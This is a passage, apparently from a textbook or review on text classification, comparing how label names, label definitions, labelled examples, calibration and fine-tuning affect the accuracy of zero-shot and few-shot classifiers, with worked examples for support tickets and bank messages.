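Azizi and colleagues measured how much label names and definitions each contribute to a model's answers. They tested four open typed decision models: VON (395 million parameters) and three versions of LAYA (322 to 421 million). For comparison, they scored labels with ordinary language models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Mistral families. Each model answered the same questions several times, while they changed only the names and definitions of the options.

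They began with 833 questions from three public datasets, one of film reviews to classify as positive or negative and two of entailment. The table gives the accuracy of VON and of LAYA's typed-decisions version:

| What the options contained | LAYA | VON |
|---|---|---|
| Usual names and definitions | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Usual names only | 85.6% | 51.0% |
| Definitions, with options called A, B and so on | 79.7% | 85.1% |
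| Definitions, each under another class's name | 13.6% | 85.1% |
| Neither | 56.9% | 51.0% |

LAYA did as well without the definitions as with them, even though it scored 79.7% when they were its only source of information. The definitions may have added nothing when they contained the same information as the names. But when the two disagreed, for example when the option defined as a favourable review was named "negative", LAYA's answers usually followed the name. VON depended on the definitions instead, with the same accuracy under any names and a fall to chance level without definitions.

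A confidence threshold would not have caught LAYA's errors when the label names were swapped. With the usual names, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 81% of the time. With swapped names, this fell to 24%, so a system that sent only low-confidence answers to a person for review would have tended to send correct answers and miss the errors.

### PolicyBench: a rule that appears only in the definition

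Ignoring the definitions does little harm when a label name like "positive" is clear on its own. But the name "escalate" doesn't specify a company's rule for which support tickets to escalate. Azizi and colleagues built PolicyBench, the set of artificial support tickets mentioned earlier, to test this situation, with the options "escalate" and "hold".

A program generates the tickets from templates with six attributes. There are seven policies, including the one about refunds for Enterprise customers. Some have a single condition and others combine conditions with "and", "or" or "not". Because the program computes the right answer from the attributes, the gold labels contain no annotator errors. Models without the definitions scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

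| Model | "Escalate" and "hold" | A and B | "Escalate" and "hold" exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA, typed-decisions version | 74.2% | 89.3% | 83.6% |
| LAYA, English version | 79.1% | 86.9% | 53.0% |
| LAYA, multilingual version | 63.5% | 63.1% | 67.3% |
| VON | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 90.9% | 83.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.3% | 87.7% | 86.7% |

Meaningless label names raised accuracy by 15.1 points for LAYA's typed-decisions version and by 12 to 15 points for the two language models. The table leaves out Llama-3.1-8B because that model is strongly biased towards one answer.

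"Escalate" is a correct name, but its ordinary meaning can compete with the policy. An angry complaint sounds like something to escalate, while a polite refund request does not. The name also pulled LAYA towards a fixed answer. With the usual names, its typed-decisions version gave 63% of tickets the same answer it gave an empty ticket, compared with 52% when the labels were named A and B. A perfect classifier would do so for exactly half the tickets. Contextual calibration recovered only 3.9 of the 15.1 points, though, so this bias can't be the whole explanation.

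The direction of the effect is hard to predict. Swapping the two names improved one version of LAYA but lowered another's accuracy almost to chance. Telling the typed-decisions version that the names were arbitrary and only the definitions mattered raised its accuracy by just 1.4 points.

Definitions can also introduce bias. In an early version of PolicyBench, LAYA's typed-decisions version favoured whichever option had the more specific definition. "Hold" was defined as "none of the above applies", and swapping the letters A and B between the definitions changed the model's accuracy by 6.6 points. This looked like a preference for one letter, but the difference vanished when Azizi and colleagues replaced the catch-all with an explicit negation of the policy.

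### A line of formatting or the decision head?

Sun and Xu (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, had already found a similar effect in Jev and two open models. They used 1,200 workflow decisions, such as whether an invoice matches the order and the delivery. Each option had a name and a definition, and they swapped the two definitions and changed nothing else. In LAYA, this changed 76.9% of the answers when the names were "no" and "yes", but only 6.5% when they were 0 and 1. In Jev, it changed 32.5% with "no" and "yes" and about 2% with neutral names. Asking Jev the same question twice changed at most 1.3% of its answers.

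Random strings such as "xg6a6" behaved like neutral names. Sun and Xu conclude that the harm comes from the opposite meanings of words like "no" and "yes", not from renaming itself.

They attribute the size of the effect to the decision head, the model's readout. LAYA scores a single marker token per option. Open-Jev, the other open model, averages the vectors of all the words in the option, so a one-word name has little influence compared with a long definition. On a larger set of 1,800 decisions, swapping the definitions attached to "no" and "yes" changed 80.5% of LAYA's answers and 19.5% of Open-Jev's.

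That comparison is weak evidence about the head because the two models are also built on different encoders. Tang and Zheng likewise note that the study did not isolate the effect of averaging. Averaging also does not explain some of Open-Jev's own results. Exchanging the definitions changed 47.8% of its answers when the labels were named "false" and "true", and 26.0% when they were named A and B, although those names are as short as "no" and "yes".

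Azizi and colleagues found a simpler cause in the code. LAYA writes each option into the model's input as its name, a colon and its definition. VON writes only the definition, and uses the name just to report the answer. They changed this one expression in each system, without retraining either:

| | PolicyBench, usual names | PolicyBench, A and B | Public tasks, usual names | Public tasks, exchanged names |
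|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA as released | 74.2% | 89.3% | 84.9% | 13.6% |
| LAYA with names removed | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| VON as released | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| VON with names added | 87.5% | 90.8% | 85.7% | 22.8% |

Removing the names was bound to work, because a model can't respond to text it never receives. The change to VON is more informative. With the names in its input, VON made nearly the same errors as LAYA, even though its weights and decision head hadn't changed. The language models in the PolicyBench test also show the effect but have no such decision head, so the head can't be the cause.

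The head could still influence the size of the effect, which Sun and Xu measured. Testing this would require training both kinds of head on the same encoder and data. Neither study explains why a model that receives both the name and the definition gives so much weight to the name. Perhaps the name alone is enough to answer most training questions, so the model rarely needs the definition during training.

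Removing the label names can lower accuracy when the names are informative. It lowered LAYA's accuracy by 4.2 points on the public tasks, where they are, but raised it by 14.9 points on PolicyBench. Replacing the names with letters can lower accuracy much more when there are many options. When Sun and Xu did this on 683 questions with 3 to 16 options, accuracy fell from 56.4% to 27.8%. With 16 options it was 14.1%, the same as the share of questions whose right answer was listed first, so the model was probably just picking the first option.

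### Familiar names, jargon and codes

Companies often want to use names they already have as labels, such as department names, abbreviations and internal codes. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested how well such names work with Ru-Jev, a Russian-language cross-encoder with 307 million parameters. The model sorted the same 1,000 voice-assistant requests into 18 categories, such as weather and alarms, under each of ten sets of names.

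Beskorovainyi compared two releases of the model. The earlier one had seen each of these categories in training under an English name and an ordinary Russian word. Training for the later release added more wordings, including Russian phrases for these categories and, for a separate set of 60 intents, English names spelled in Cyrillic letters. The table shows accuracy when the model chose among five categories, and among all 18:

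| Wording | Earlier, 5 options | Later, 5 options | Earlier, 18 options | Later, 18 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English name | 95.7% | 96.2% | 89.4% | 90.0% |
| Descriptive sentence | 93.9% | 95.8% | 84.8% | 87.8% |
| Department name ("weather service") | 83.5% | 86.9% | 63.2% | 73.3% |
| Office slang ("forecaster" for weather) | 64.8% | 78.0% | 42.8% | 47.6% |
| Jargon borrowed from English | 63.3% | 85.5% | 43.1% | 64.0% |
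| Three-letter abbreviation | 40.3% | 37.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Opaque code | 26.5% | 27.0% | 10.4% | 14.6% |
| Guessing | 20.0% | 20.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

Both releases had trained on labelled requests from all 18 categories, so they could recognise a question about the weather. But the earlier release's score fell 32 points when the categories were given jargon names, because what it had learned about each category was tied to that category's familiar names.

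More varied training helped with jargon, but it couldn't supply a meaning that a code doesn't contain. The small lead over guessing on codes is doubtful, because it disappeared when Beskorovainyi left out codes that overlapped with strings in the training data. With five options, accuracy was then 13.5% for the earlier release and 16.8% for the later one, both below the 20% expected from guessing.

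Beskorovainyi gives several reasons for caution about the comparison. Besides their wordings, the releases differ in other ways, such as how the data was split and how long training lasted. The jargon test was not blind, because the Cyrillic spellings were added to training to raise that score. On the jargon names that don't overlap with training strings, three runs of the earlier recipe differed by almost 10 points. The general questions category also accounts for several of the gains. The earlier release almost never predicted it under its slang name, and without this category the gain on slang with 18 options disappears.

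The jargon gain is better supported. Most of it remained after a correction for the model's preference for particular labels, and it appeared again in a second training run. Two runs that left out the Cyrillic spellings by mistake scored only 59% to 62% on jargon, which suggests that those spellings produced the gain. But the study covers one task in one language, with one set of names for each style, all written by the project's author or AI assistants.

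Higher accuracy did not always make the model safer to use. On jargon questions with 18 options, the later release was right more often, but it also gave more wrong answers with confidence above 0.8, up from 79 to 109 per 1,000 questions.

### Why definitions hurt in one study and helped in another

Earlier studies seem to disagree about definitions. Yin and colleagues compared entailment hypotheses that used only the label name, only its WordNet definition, or both. They tested three entailment models and a combination of them on three tasks. Definitions alone did worse than names alone in all twelve comparisons. On topics, the combined models were 48.4% accurate with names alone and 26.0% accurate with definitions alone.

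The hypotheses suggest why. The definition of "shelter" produces the hypothesis that people need "a structure that provides privacy and protection from danger". A report that a flood left families homeless supports "The people there need shelter" much more directly than it supports this claim about privacy. The definition of "anger" begins with "a strong emotion", which is also true of joy. WordNet's definitions explain words to readers rather than list what a text must contain to belong to a category.

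Using a label's definition as well as its name sometimes helped. For emotions, the combined models scored 18.3 with names alone, 9.0 with definitions alone, and 25.2 with both.

Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel (2023), in *The Benefits of Label-Description Training for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, used label definitions to train the model. For a topic such as "Sports", they used the label itself, three related words, a dictionary definition and the first sentence of the Wikipedia article as short training texts, each labeled "Sports". For sentiment, they wrote phrases like "It was terrible". They trained RoBERTa, an early language model that fills in blanks, to complete prompts such as "Topic: ___" with the right label word. They used no training texts from the datasets on which they tested the model.

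Average accuracy over nine topic and sentiment datasets rose from 54.7% to 72.2% for the smaller version of RoBERTa, and from 58.8% to 77.7% for the larger one. Accuracy also depended less on the wording of the prompt. Across 14 prompts, the standard deviation of the smaller model's accuracy fell from 9.7 points to 2.5 on average.

Part of the gain probably came from learning the task, since the untrained model often left some labels unused. On film reviews with five levels of sentiment, the larger model's F1 score for "very positive" rose from 12 to 58. Training helped even when Gao and colleagues deliberately mismatched the labels and the answer words, so that the right answer for a text about sports might be "business". The smaller model then averaged 64.8%, 10 points above the untrained model's average with correctly matched words.

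The two studies used definitions differently, so their results do not conflict. Yin and colleagues replaced a familiar word with an awkward definition at test time and left the model unchanged. Gao and colleagues kept the name, added several other descriptions and adjusted the model's weights to connect them. They also put the same descriptions into a prompt for GPT-3.5, without training it, and accuracy rose on all nine datasets, for example from 70.1% to 84.2% on Wikipedia topics. A definition can therefore help even an unchanged model if it supplements the name instead of replacing it.

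It also matters whether a label's definition comes from a dictionary or from the dataset itself. Gao and colleagues noticed that the dictionary entry for "World" did not describe the international news that this label covers in one of their datasets. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, tests language models with each kind of definition. In that collection, "budget" includes check stubs and requests for campaign contributions, which a dictionary definition would not mention.

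### Adding retrieved knowledge to labels

A strong language model can now write the definitions. In *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol only a list of labels and a description of the task. The model wrote a definition and some search keywords for each label, and boundary rules for pairs of labels that looked easy to confuse. For example, a rule might assign work on algorithms to computer science and work on circuits to electrical engineering.

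A much smaller model then classifies the texts. For each text, the system retrieves the 15 most promising labels by combining two rankings, one from embeddings and one from matching words. It also retrieves up to five boundary rules that apply to pairs among those 15 and resemble the text. The small model receives these labels, their definitions and the rules, and picks one label. On BANKING77, the two small models had these accuracies:

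| What the small model received | Qwen3.5-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 names | 68.77% | 61.17% |
| All names with definitions | 72.95% | 65.91% |
| 15 retrieved names with definitions | 77.05% | 67.76% |
| The same, with boundary rules | 77.45% | 73.44% |

Boundary rules made almost no difference for Qwen but added nearly 6 points for Ministral. The gain from retrieval is harder to interpret because the results with all the definitions come from a separate method, Gen-Z. Retrieval also limits accuracy, because the right label was missing from the 15 candidates for 2.8% of messages, and the small model could not classify those correctly.

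GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.01% when it classified the messages itself, so the written label knowledge gave the small model only part of Sol's ability. Sol cost $4.11 per 1,000 messages, compared with $0.06 for the small model. Including the $3.40 spent on writing the label knowledge, the small model becomes cheaper overall after about 840 messages, though the bank would have to accept its lower accuracy.

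Wu and colleagues did not give GPT-5.6 Sol any examples from the datasets. But BANKING77 is public, so the model may already have learned how that dataset separates its intents, and a bank with newly invented categories might gain less.

### Testing the wording of a support-ticket label

Suppose a software company plans to sort support tickets into "urgent" and "routine" so that it can wake an engineer at night if a customer can't use its product at all. "Urgent" is a poor name because customers use the word for all sorts of problems, as in "URGENT: our invoice has the old address". The name should describe the rule as closely as a few words can, for example "product unusable".

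The definition should be a literal criterion that someone could check against the ticket, such as "The customer reports that they cannot use the product at all." With a phrase like "serious problems that need fast attention", the result depends on how the model interprets "serious" and "fast". The other option, "product usable", needs a similarly long and detailed definition, such as "The customer can use at least part of the product, or reports no problem using it." PolicyBench showed that defining it as "none of the above" is risky.

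Next comes the two-call test that Azizi and colleagues propose. The company sends the same ticket twice with the same definitions, once with the planned names and once with A and B, and compares the probabilities for the same definition. Suppose it tries this with the invoice ticket and the original names:

| Names | Probability of "cannot use the product at all" |
|---|---|
| "Urgent" and "routine" | 0.70 |
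| A and B | 0.08 |

The names affect the answer, and the label "urgent" would wake an engineer over an address. The test needs no gold labels or access to the model's weights, so it also works on hosted models. On a hosted model, the company should first send the same request twice, because the probabilities may vary slightly even when nothing in the request changes. It should also try the test on a few dozen tickets, since the names may matter for only some of them.

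Identical probabilities mean that the names have no effect, as in VON, so the definitions have to contain all the information the model needs to tell the categories apart. Identical decisions are less reassuring, because a model that can't do the task may give every ticket the same answer whatever the names are. The company can check for this by including some obvious outages and some obvious invoice questions among the test tickets.

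The two-call test shows whether the names matter, but not which ones are best. To find out, the company can label 400 tickets by hand, making sure that they include enough outages, and try several wordings on half of them. It might get these results:

| Names, with the same definitions | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| "Urgent" and "routine" | 0.74 |
| "Product unusable" and "product usable" | 0.91 |
| "Total outage" and "no total outage" | 0.89 |
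| A and B | 0.88 |

It would then choose "product unusable" and measure its score once on the other 200 tickets, because the best of four results is probably partly luck. It should report that score along with the range across the four wordings, 0.74 to 0.91, so readers can see that the classifier could become much less accurate if a colleague renames the option next year.

The company should report this range separately for each task. Ha, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?*, described the same labels in English, in Vietnamese and in both languages. Switching from English to Vietnamese raised the macro-F1 of one open model, Quyet, by only 0.4 points on average over 12 tests, but Quyet gained 21 points on one entailment test and lost 14 on a hate-speech test. Jev's average stayed within 0.35 points across the three versions, but its score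 on flight-booking intents fell by almost 5 points with Vietnamese descriptions. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested label wordings on Reddit discussions of misinformation and found that more specific labels helped only when they matched how people discussed the topic.

If the company has to keep "urgent", perhaps because other software depends on that label, it can continue to run both versions and have a person read the tickets on which they disagree. Azizi and colleagues tried this on PolicyBench with LAYA's typed-decisions version. The two answers differed on 19% of the tickets, and the answer under the usual names was wrong for 90% of those. Accuracy was 89.2% on the remaining tickets, compared with 74.2% on the whole set.

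## Adding a few labelled examples

By noon, the bank's staff have labelled 20 of the morning's messages "card swallowed by machine". Those messages contain information that the category's name lacks. For example, one labelled message about a card kept by a shop's payment terminal shows that the category covers such cases, which the name leaves unclear. Some boundaries are almost impossible to guess without examples, as with the class "Unknown" in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, where the zero-shot models did far worse than the trained classifiers.

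Examples can also show how common each category is. In the financial news sentences that Iqbal and colleagues used for development, 59.5% were neutral, but Jev gave "neutral" an average probability of only 41.0%, and Nimble-9B only 22.7%. A random sample of labelled sentences would reveal this mismatch, but a sample with ten sentences from each class would not, because the collector chose its proportions. Examples also show how customers write ("atm ate it!!"), although unlabelled messages show that too.

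### Averaging examples into the label vectors

With an embedding model, the simplest way to use examples is to average their vectors with the vector of the label name. If $\ell_y$ is the vector of the name, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the vectors of the examples, and the name counts as much as $w$ examples, the new label vector is

$$v_y = \frac{w\,\ell_y + x_1 + \dots + x_n}{w + n}$$

Suppose the names of two labels lie at A (1, 0) and B (0, 1), but the texts that the annotators labelled A cluster at (0.5, 0.87). A new text at that point has a cosine of 0.50 with A and 0.87 with B, so the classifier wrongly predicts B. Now add four examples of each class, with $w = 2$. For simplicity, let all the A examples lie at (0.5, 0.87) and all the B examples at (−0.2, 0.98). The vector for A becomes

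$$\frac{2\,(1, 0) + 4\,(0.5, 0.87)}{6} = (0.67, 0.58)$$

and the same calculation moves B to (−0.13, 0.99). The prediction changes to A:

| Label vectors | Cosine with A | Cosine with B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 0.50 | 0.87 | B |
| Names and one example each | 0.76 | 0.83 | B |
| Names and two examples each | 0.87 | 0.81 | A |
| Names and four examples each | 0.95 | 0.79 | A |

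Real examples are scattered, and the name keeps one unusual example from moving the label too far. Suppose single texts typically lie a distance $\sigma$ from the centre of their class, and names lie a distance $\tau$ from it. Under the standard assumption that both errors are normally distributed, the best weight for the name is $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, so a misleading name should count for less. A's name is five times as far from its texts as B's is, so ideally its weight would be about 1/25 as large. But the bank could estimate those distances only from the same few examples, so a single weight for all labels is safer.

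Averaging also relies on each class forming one cluster. If half the A texts lay on one side of the B texts and half on the other, the A average could fall among the B texts. Logistic regression on the embeddings is more flexible than averaging because it learns a weight for each dimension. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Zschache and Hartwig in which logistic regression, trained on 189 examples, was more accurate than every zero-shot language model they tested.

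### Correcting the score of each class

Per-class bias correction leaves the model unchanged and multiplies the probability of each class by a constant. It is usual to write the constant as $e^{b_y}$, so that $b_y$ is a bias added to the log-probability:

$$\tilde{p}(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{b_y}$$

Contextual calibration has the same form, but it takes the constants from the classifier's probabilities for an empty message. Here we choose them to fit labelled examples. If those examples show that the classifier gives swallowed cards half the probability it should, we double that category's probability and rescale.

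In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan fitted such biases on 400 labelled examples from TB-Dense, a dataset about the order of events in news stories. This raised Jev's score from 54.3 to 60.0. The correction is much less reliable without labels. When Iqbal and colleagues estimated the biases from inputs without content, macro-F1 fell for every zero-shot system on both financial sentiment and hate speech, by 7.6 to 27.0 points.

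The method needs few labelled examples because it learns only one number per class, but this also means it can't learn a new boundary. With two classes, it can only move the threshold between them. If a message about a stolen card scores higher for "card swallowed by machine" than a message about a swallowed card does, no threshold classifies both correctly.

### Training an encoder or a language model

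*Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (Tunstall et al., 2022) introduced SetFit, which fine-tunes a sentence encoder on pairs of labelled examples. This training moves the vectors of texts with the same label closer together and those of texts with different labels further apart. SetFit then trains an ordinary classifier on the resulting vectors.

$K$ examples give $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. With eight messages about swallowed cards and eight about lost ones, there are 120 pairs, of which 56 have matching labels and 64 don't. The encoder gets many comparisons to learn from, but the bank still has only 16 labels as evidence of where the boundary between the two categories lies.

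Unlike averaging, which moves the label vectors, SetFit moves the text vectors, so it can strengthen a distinction that the encoder barely represented, such as the one between sport and wrongdoing in sport. SetFit as described does not use label names, so it needs examples of every class.

Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, is a cheap way to train a language model. It freezes each large table of weights $W$ and learns a correction that is the product of two thin tables:

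$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the number in $W$. QLoRA also stores the frozen weights at low precision to save memory.

A language model with LoRA can use the names of the classes before it is trained on any labelled examples, whereas an encoder with a new output layer has to learn each class from labelled examples, as the bank's old classifier did. LoRA should therefore need fewer labels, especially when there are many classes.

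Fine-tuning can make it harder to change a category's meaning later. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two small language models on each of three sets of political texts, then reassigned the definitions so that each belonged to a different label. Fine-tuning made the models keep to the original labels more often in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 4.6 to 29.4 points. It clearly made them follow the new definitions more often in only one combination, by 2 points. A bank would normally make less drastic changes than swapping whole definitions, but the result suggests that a bank that revises a definition should also relabel its examples and train again.

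### Putting examples in the prompt

A language model can also use examples without being trained on them. The prompt includes some labelled texts, called demonstrations, before the text to classify. The demonstrations can be the same for every text, or the system can retrieve the labelled examples most similar to each new text.

Mishra and colleagues compared these choices on news reports of US protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan and sentences from party platforms. They used weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to how common each class is. The table shows test scores for Mistral-7B, a small language model:

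| Prompt | Protests | Political violence | Party platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 0.658 | 0.548 | 0.404 |
| Definitions and nearest examples | 0.677 | 0.774 | 0.551 |
| Nearest examples only | 0.710 | 0.778 | 0.555 |

Adding the nearest labelled examples helped a great deal on two of the tasks, but adding the definitions as well did not help Mistral. Random examples lowered the score in all 12 comparisons. For party platforms, covering every category by retrieving two examples from each of the 49 gave a score of 0.513, lower than the 0.551 from the eight nearest examples overall.

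Mishra and colleagues then left out the language model and predicted the most common label among the retrieved examples. On political violence and party platforms, this vote achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that Mistral got from the examples. The language model added most when the retrieved examples had different labels. When they all had the same label, the vote did as well or better. The vote is therefore a good first method to try with a pool of labelled texts, since it needs only an embedding model and almost no computation.

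The choice of examples matters less as their number grows. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found that retrieving examples on BANKING77 beat choosing them at random by 51.5 points with one example, but by only 4.9 with 1,500. For a long-context version of Llama-2, which was weak to begin with, going from 10 to 1,000 random examples raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points across five datasets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the strongest models of 2024, levelled off quickly on CLINC150, and part of their gain came from producing fewer labels that weren't on the list.

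### What demonstrations teach

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that accuracy barely fell when the labels in demonstrations were replaced with random ones. The demonstrations helped because they showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of the answer. On this account, demonstrations mainly help a model recognise a task it can already do, rather than teach it which texts go with which labels.

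In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues flipped the labels instead, so that a positive review was labelled "negative". Small models ignored the flipped labels, but large ones could follow them and could also learn to use labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar". In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), Kossen and colleagues found that flipping the labels usually made predictions significantly worse, so models do use the pairing between texts and labels.

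These results are compatible. With two classes, about half of the random labels are right and the wrong ones follow no pattern, so they give a model that can already do the task no consistent alternative rule to follow. Flipped labels do, because they all support the same one.

Krishna Kumar (2025) found in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* that newer small models don't simply ignore flipped labels. With eight flipped demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews fell from 90.4% to 47.4%. That is close to guessing, so the model neither kept its old rule nor learned the new one. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, correct demonstrations raised accuracy from 40.6% to 78.4%, and flipped ones raised it to 71.6%. Most of the gain from correct demonstrations must therefore have come from something other than correct labels, as Min and colleagues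 would predict.

A model can also depend heavily on which labels appear in the demonstrations, whether or not those labels are correct. In *In-Context Fixation* (2026), accuracy fell to 12% or less when all the demonstrations had the same label. When the labels were five nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words. The models tested had 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

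This could cause errors whenever a prompt has fewer examples than classes. Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, classified the reasons one paper cites another. They point out that three examples leave half of the six classes in one dataset without any, but their sample of 92 texts was too small to show whether this lowered accuracy.

Mishra and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to practical use, which combined reassigned definitions with retrieved examples. When the examples kept their original labels, Mistral-7B scored about 0.02 against the new definitions. When the same examples were relabelled to match the new definitions, it scored between 0.49 and 0.70. Even a model with 7 billion parameters can therefore use familiar labels in a new way if it is given the new definitions and similar examples labelled to match. The labels on the examples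 mattered here, unlike in the experiments with random labels.

To test how the model uses the labelled examples, Bertsch and colleagues prevented those far apart in the prompt from influencing each other, while still letting the new text attend to all of them. Accuracy was nearly unchanged, which suggests that the model mostly looks up similar examples instead of combining them all into a general rule. The success of the simple vote is consistent with this. None of these experiments used the strongest models of 2026, which may be better at inferring a rule from a few examples.

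### When demonstrations lower accuracy

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked five language models to sort 200 news articles into four topics. The table gives macro-F1 by the number of demonstrations:

| Model | None | One | Two | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.553 |
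| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.781 |

Llama 3.3 70B scored highest of the models with no examples and lowest with two. Two examples can show at most two of the four topics, so the model may have shifted its predictions towards those. But Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed set of examples, sorted by class, so we can't tell whether the drop came from the number of examples or the choice of them. The table uses corrected scores; the drop first looked larger because their program missed correct answers inside longer replies.

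Labelled examples can also lower accuracy when they come from a different kind of text than the passages being classified. In *LAMUS* (2026), a small Llama model classified passages from Texas criminal cases. Its accuracy fell from 67.23% without examples to 53.94% with 100 examples of generic legal text. The paper attributes the drop to the mismatch between the two kinds of text, though the length of the prompt may also have contributed.

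Matching examples don't always improve accuracy either. In *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), few-shot prompts made four of seven models less accurate at recognising types of court case. Llama 4 Maverick lost the most, 6.2 points, but its zero-shot accuracy was 98.9%, so it could have gained at most 1.1 points.

The best number of examples also varies by model. In *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (Cadeddu, Chessa and colleagues, 2025), which sorted texts by the United Nations development goal they concern, Llama 3 8B did best with three examples, GPT-4 with five and Mixtral with seven. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) classified software requirements and found that Gemma 3 4B got worse as the number of examples grew, whereas DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o held steady or improved. Any comparison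 of prompts should therefore include a zero-shot one.

The order of the examples also affects predictions. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many predictions as shuffling ten. Sorting examples by label had little effect in short prompts but lowered accuracy in long ones, by 25.7 points with 1,169 examples from CLINC150.

### How many labels a trained model needs

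A trained classifier with enough labels usually beats a zero-shot model, so it's useful to know how many labels "enough" is. Iqbal and colleagues trained models on samples of 100 to 5,000 examples, and on each full training set, and compared their macro-F1 with that of zero-shot Jev. They drew several samples of each size and counted a model as ahead only if the 95% confidence interval of its lead was entirely above zero. The table gives the range in which each model first passed this test:

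| Dataset | Classes | DeBERTa, fine-tuned | Qwen3.5-4B with QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 3 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| TREC-6 (type of question) | 6 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| HWU64 (home-assistant intents) | 64 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| CLINC150 (intents) | 150 | never clearly | 500–2,500 |

On hate speech, DeBERTa needed only 100 to 250 labelled examples to take the lead. On CLINC150, it led by just 0.4 points even after training on all 14,939 examples, and that difference was statistically uncertain.

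In the study, each system chooses from 3 to 22 options that always include the right one. For HWU64 and CLINC150, Iqbal and colleagues divided the labels into fixed groups and offered only the group that contained the correct label. A real system would first have to find that group. When the researchers trained a simple classifier to do this, it chose the wrong group for 6% to 7% of messages, and every system lost 5 to 6 points of accuracy. The label budgets for these two datasets therefore don't apply directly to a bank that offers all 77 labels at once.

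The number of labels needed rises with the number of classes, partly because the same total gives fewer examples of each. With 2,500 labels, there are 833 per class for three classes but 17 for CLINC150. Jev was also much harder to beat on CLINC150, where its macro-F1 was 0.978, than on hate speech, where it was 0.514. Results from these five datasets can't separate the effect of the number of classes from that of Jev's accuracy, but other evidence suggests that having few classes doesn't guarantee that few labels will be enough. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* describes research by Pecher and others in which trained models needed about 100 labels on average to match prompted language models, but sometimes thousands to beat zero-shot prompting on tasks with only two classes.

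As expected, reading the option names helped most when labelled examples were scarce. With 100 labelled examples on CLINC150, 50 of the 150 classes had no example, and DeBERTa scored 76.3 points below Jev, while Qwen with QLoRA scored 2.6 points below it.

### What 500 labels add

Šuppa and Kopčan compared several ways of using the same labels on 13 classification tasks. They had previously replaced the classifiers in published papers with zero-shot Jev, and on these tasks Jev had scored below the paper's own method. They chose eight because unstated labelling rules seemed to cause a large gap, and the other five by a fixed rule.

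They measured what share of the gap each method closed. On EZ-STANCE, for instance, where the task is to judge a writer's position on a claim, Jev scored 60.7 and the published method 81.2. A method that reaches 77.0 closes 16.3 of the 20.5 points, or 80%. These are the medians over the 13 tasks:

| Method | Labels used | Gap closed | Tasks on which it matched the published method |
|---|---|---|---|
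| Jev with calibration | 400 | 23% | 0 |
| Jev with optimised questions | 876–1,500 | 72% | 3 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 876–1,500 | 59% | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA | 876–1,500 | 97% | 6 |

The experiment's nominal limit was 500 training labels, but the last three methods also used 376 to 1,000 validation labels to choose among versions. The table includes these validation labels. "Matched" means a score at most 0.5 points lower.

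To optimise the questions, a language model generated new ones for Jev to answer about each text. For swallowed cards, one might be "Does the customer know where the card is?" A logistic regression then learned to predict the gold label from Jev's answers, and the search kept the questions whose answers predicted it best. This can work even when Jev picks the wrong label, as long as its answers differ between the classes. GEPA, an existing method that scores prompts by the labels they produce, closed only 35% to 40% of the gap on the first eight tasks.

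The search cost a median of $1.66 and needed no graphics processor, while LoRA needed about an hour on an H100, a powerful data-centre graphics processor. LoRA scored on average 3.7 points higher than the optimised questions (95% interval 2.6 to 5.1). The optimised questions and the fine-tuned encoders were much closer than 72% and 59% suggest. Leaving out TB-Dense, where the encoders trained erratically, their average scores were equivalent to within 2 points.

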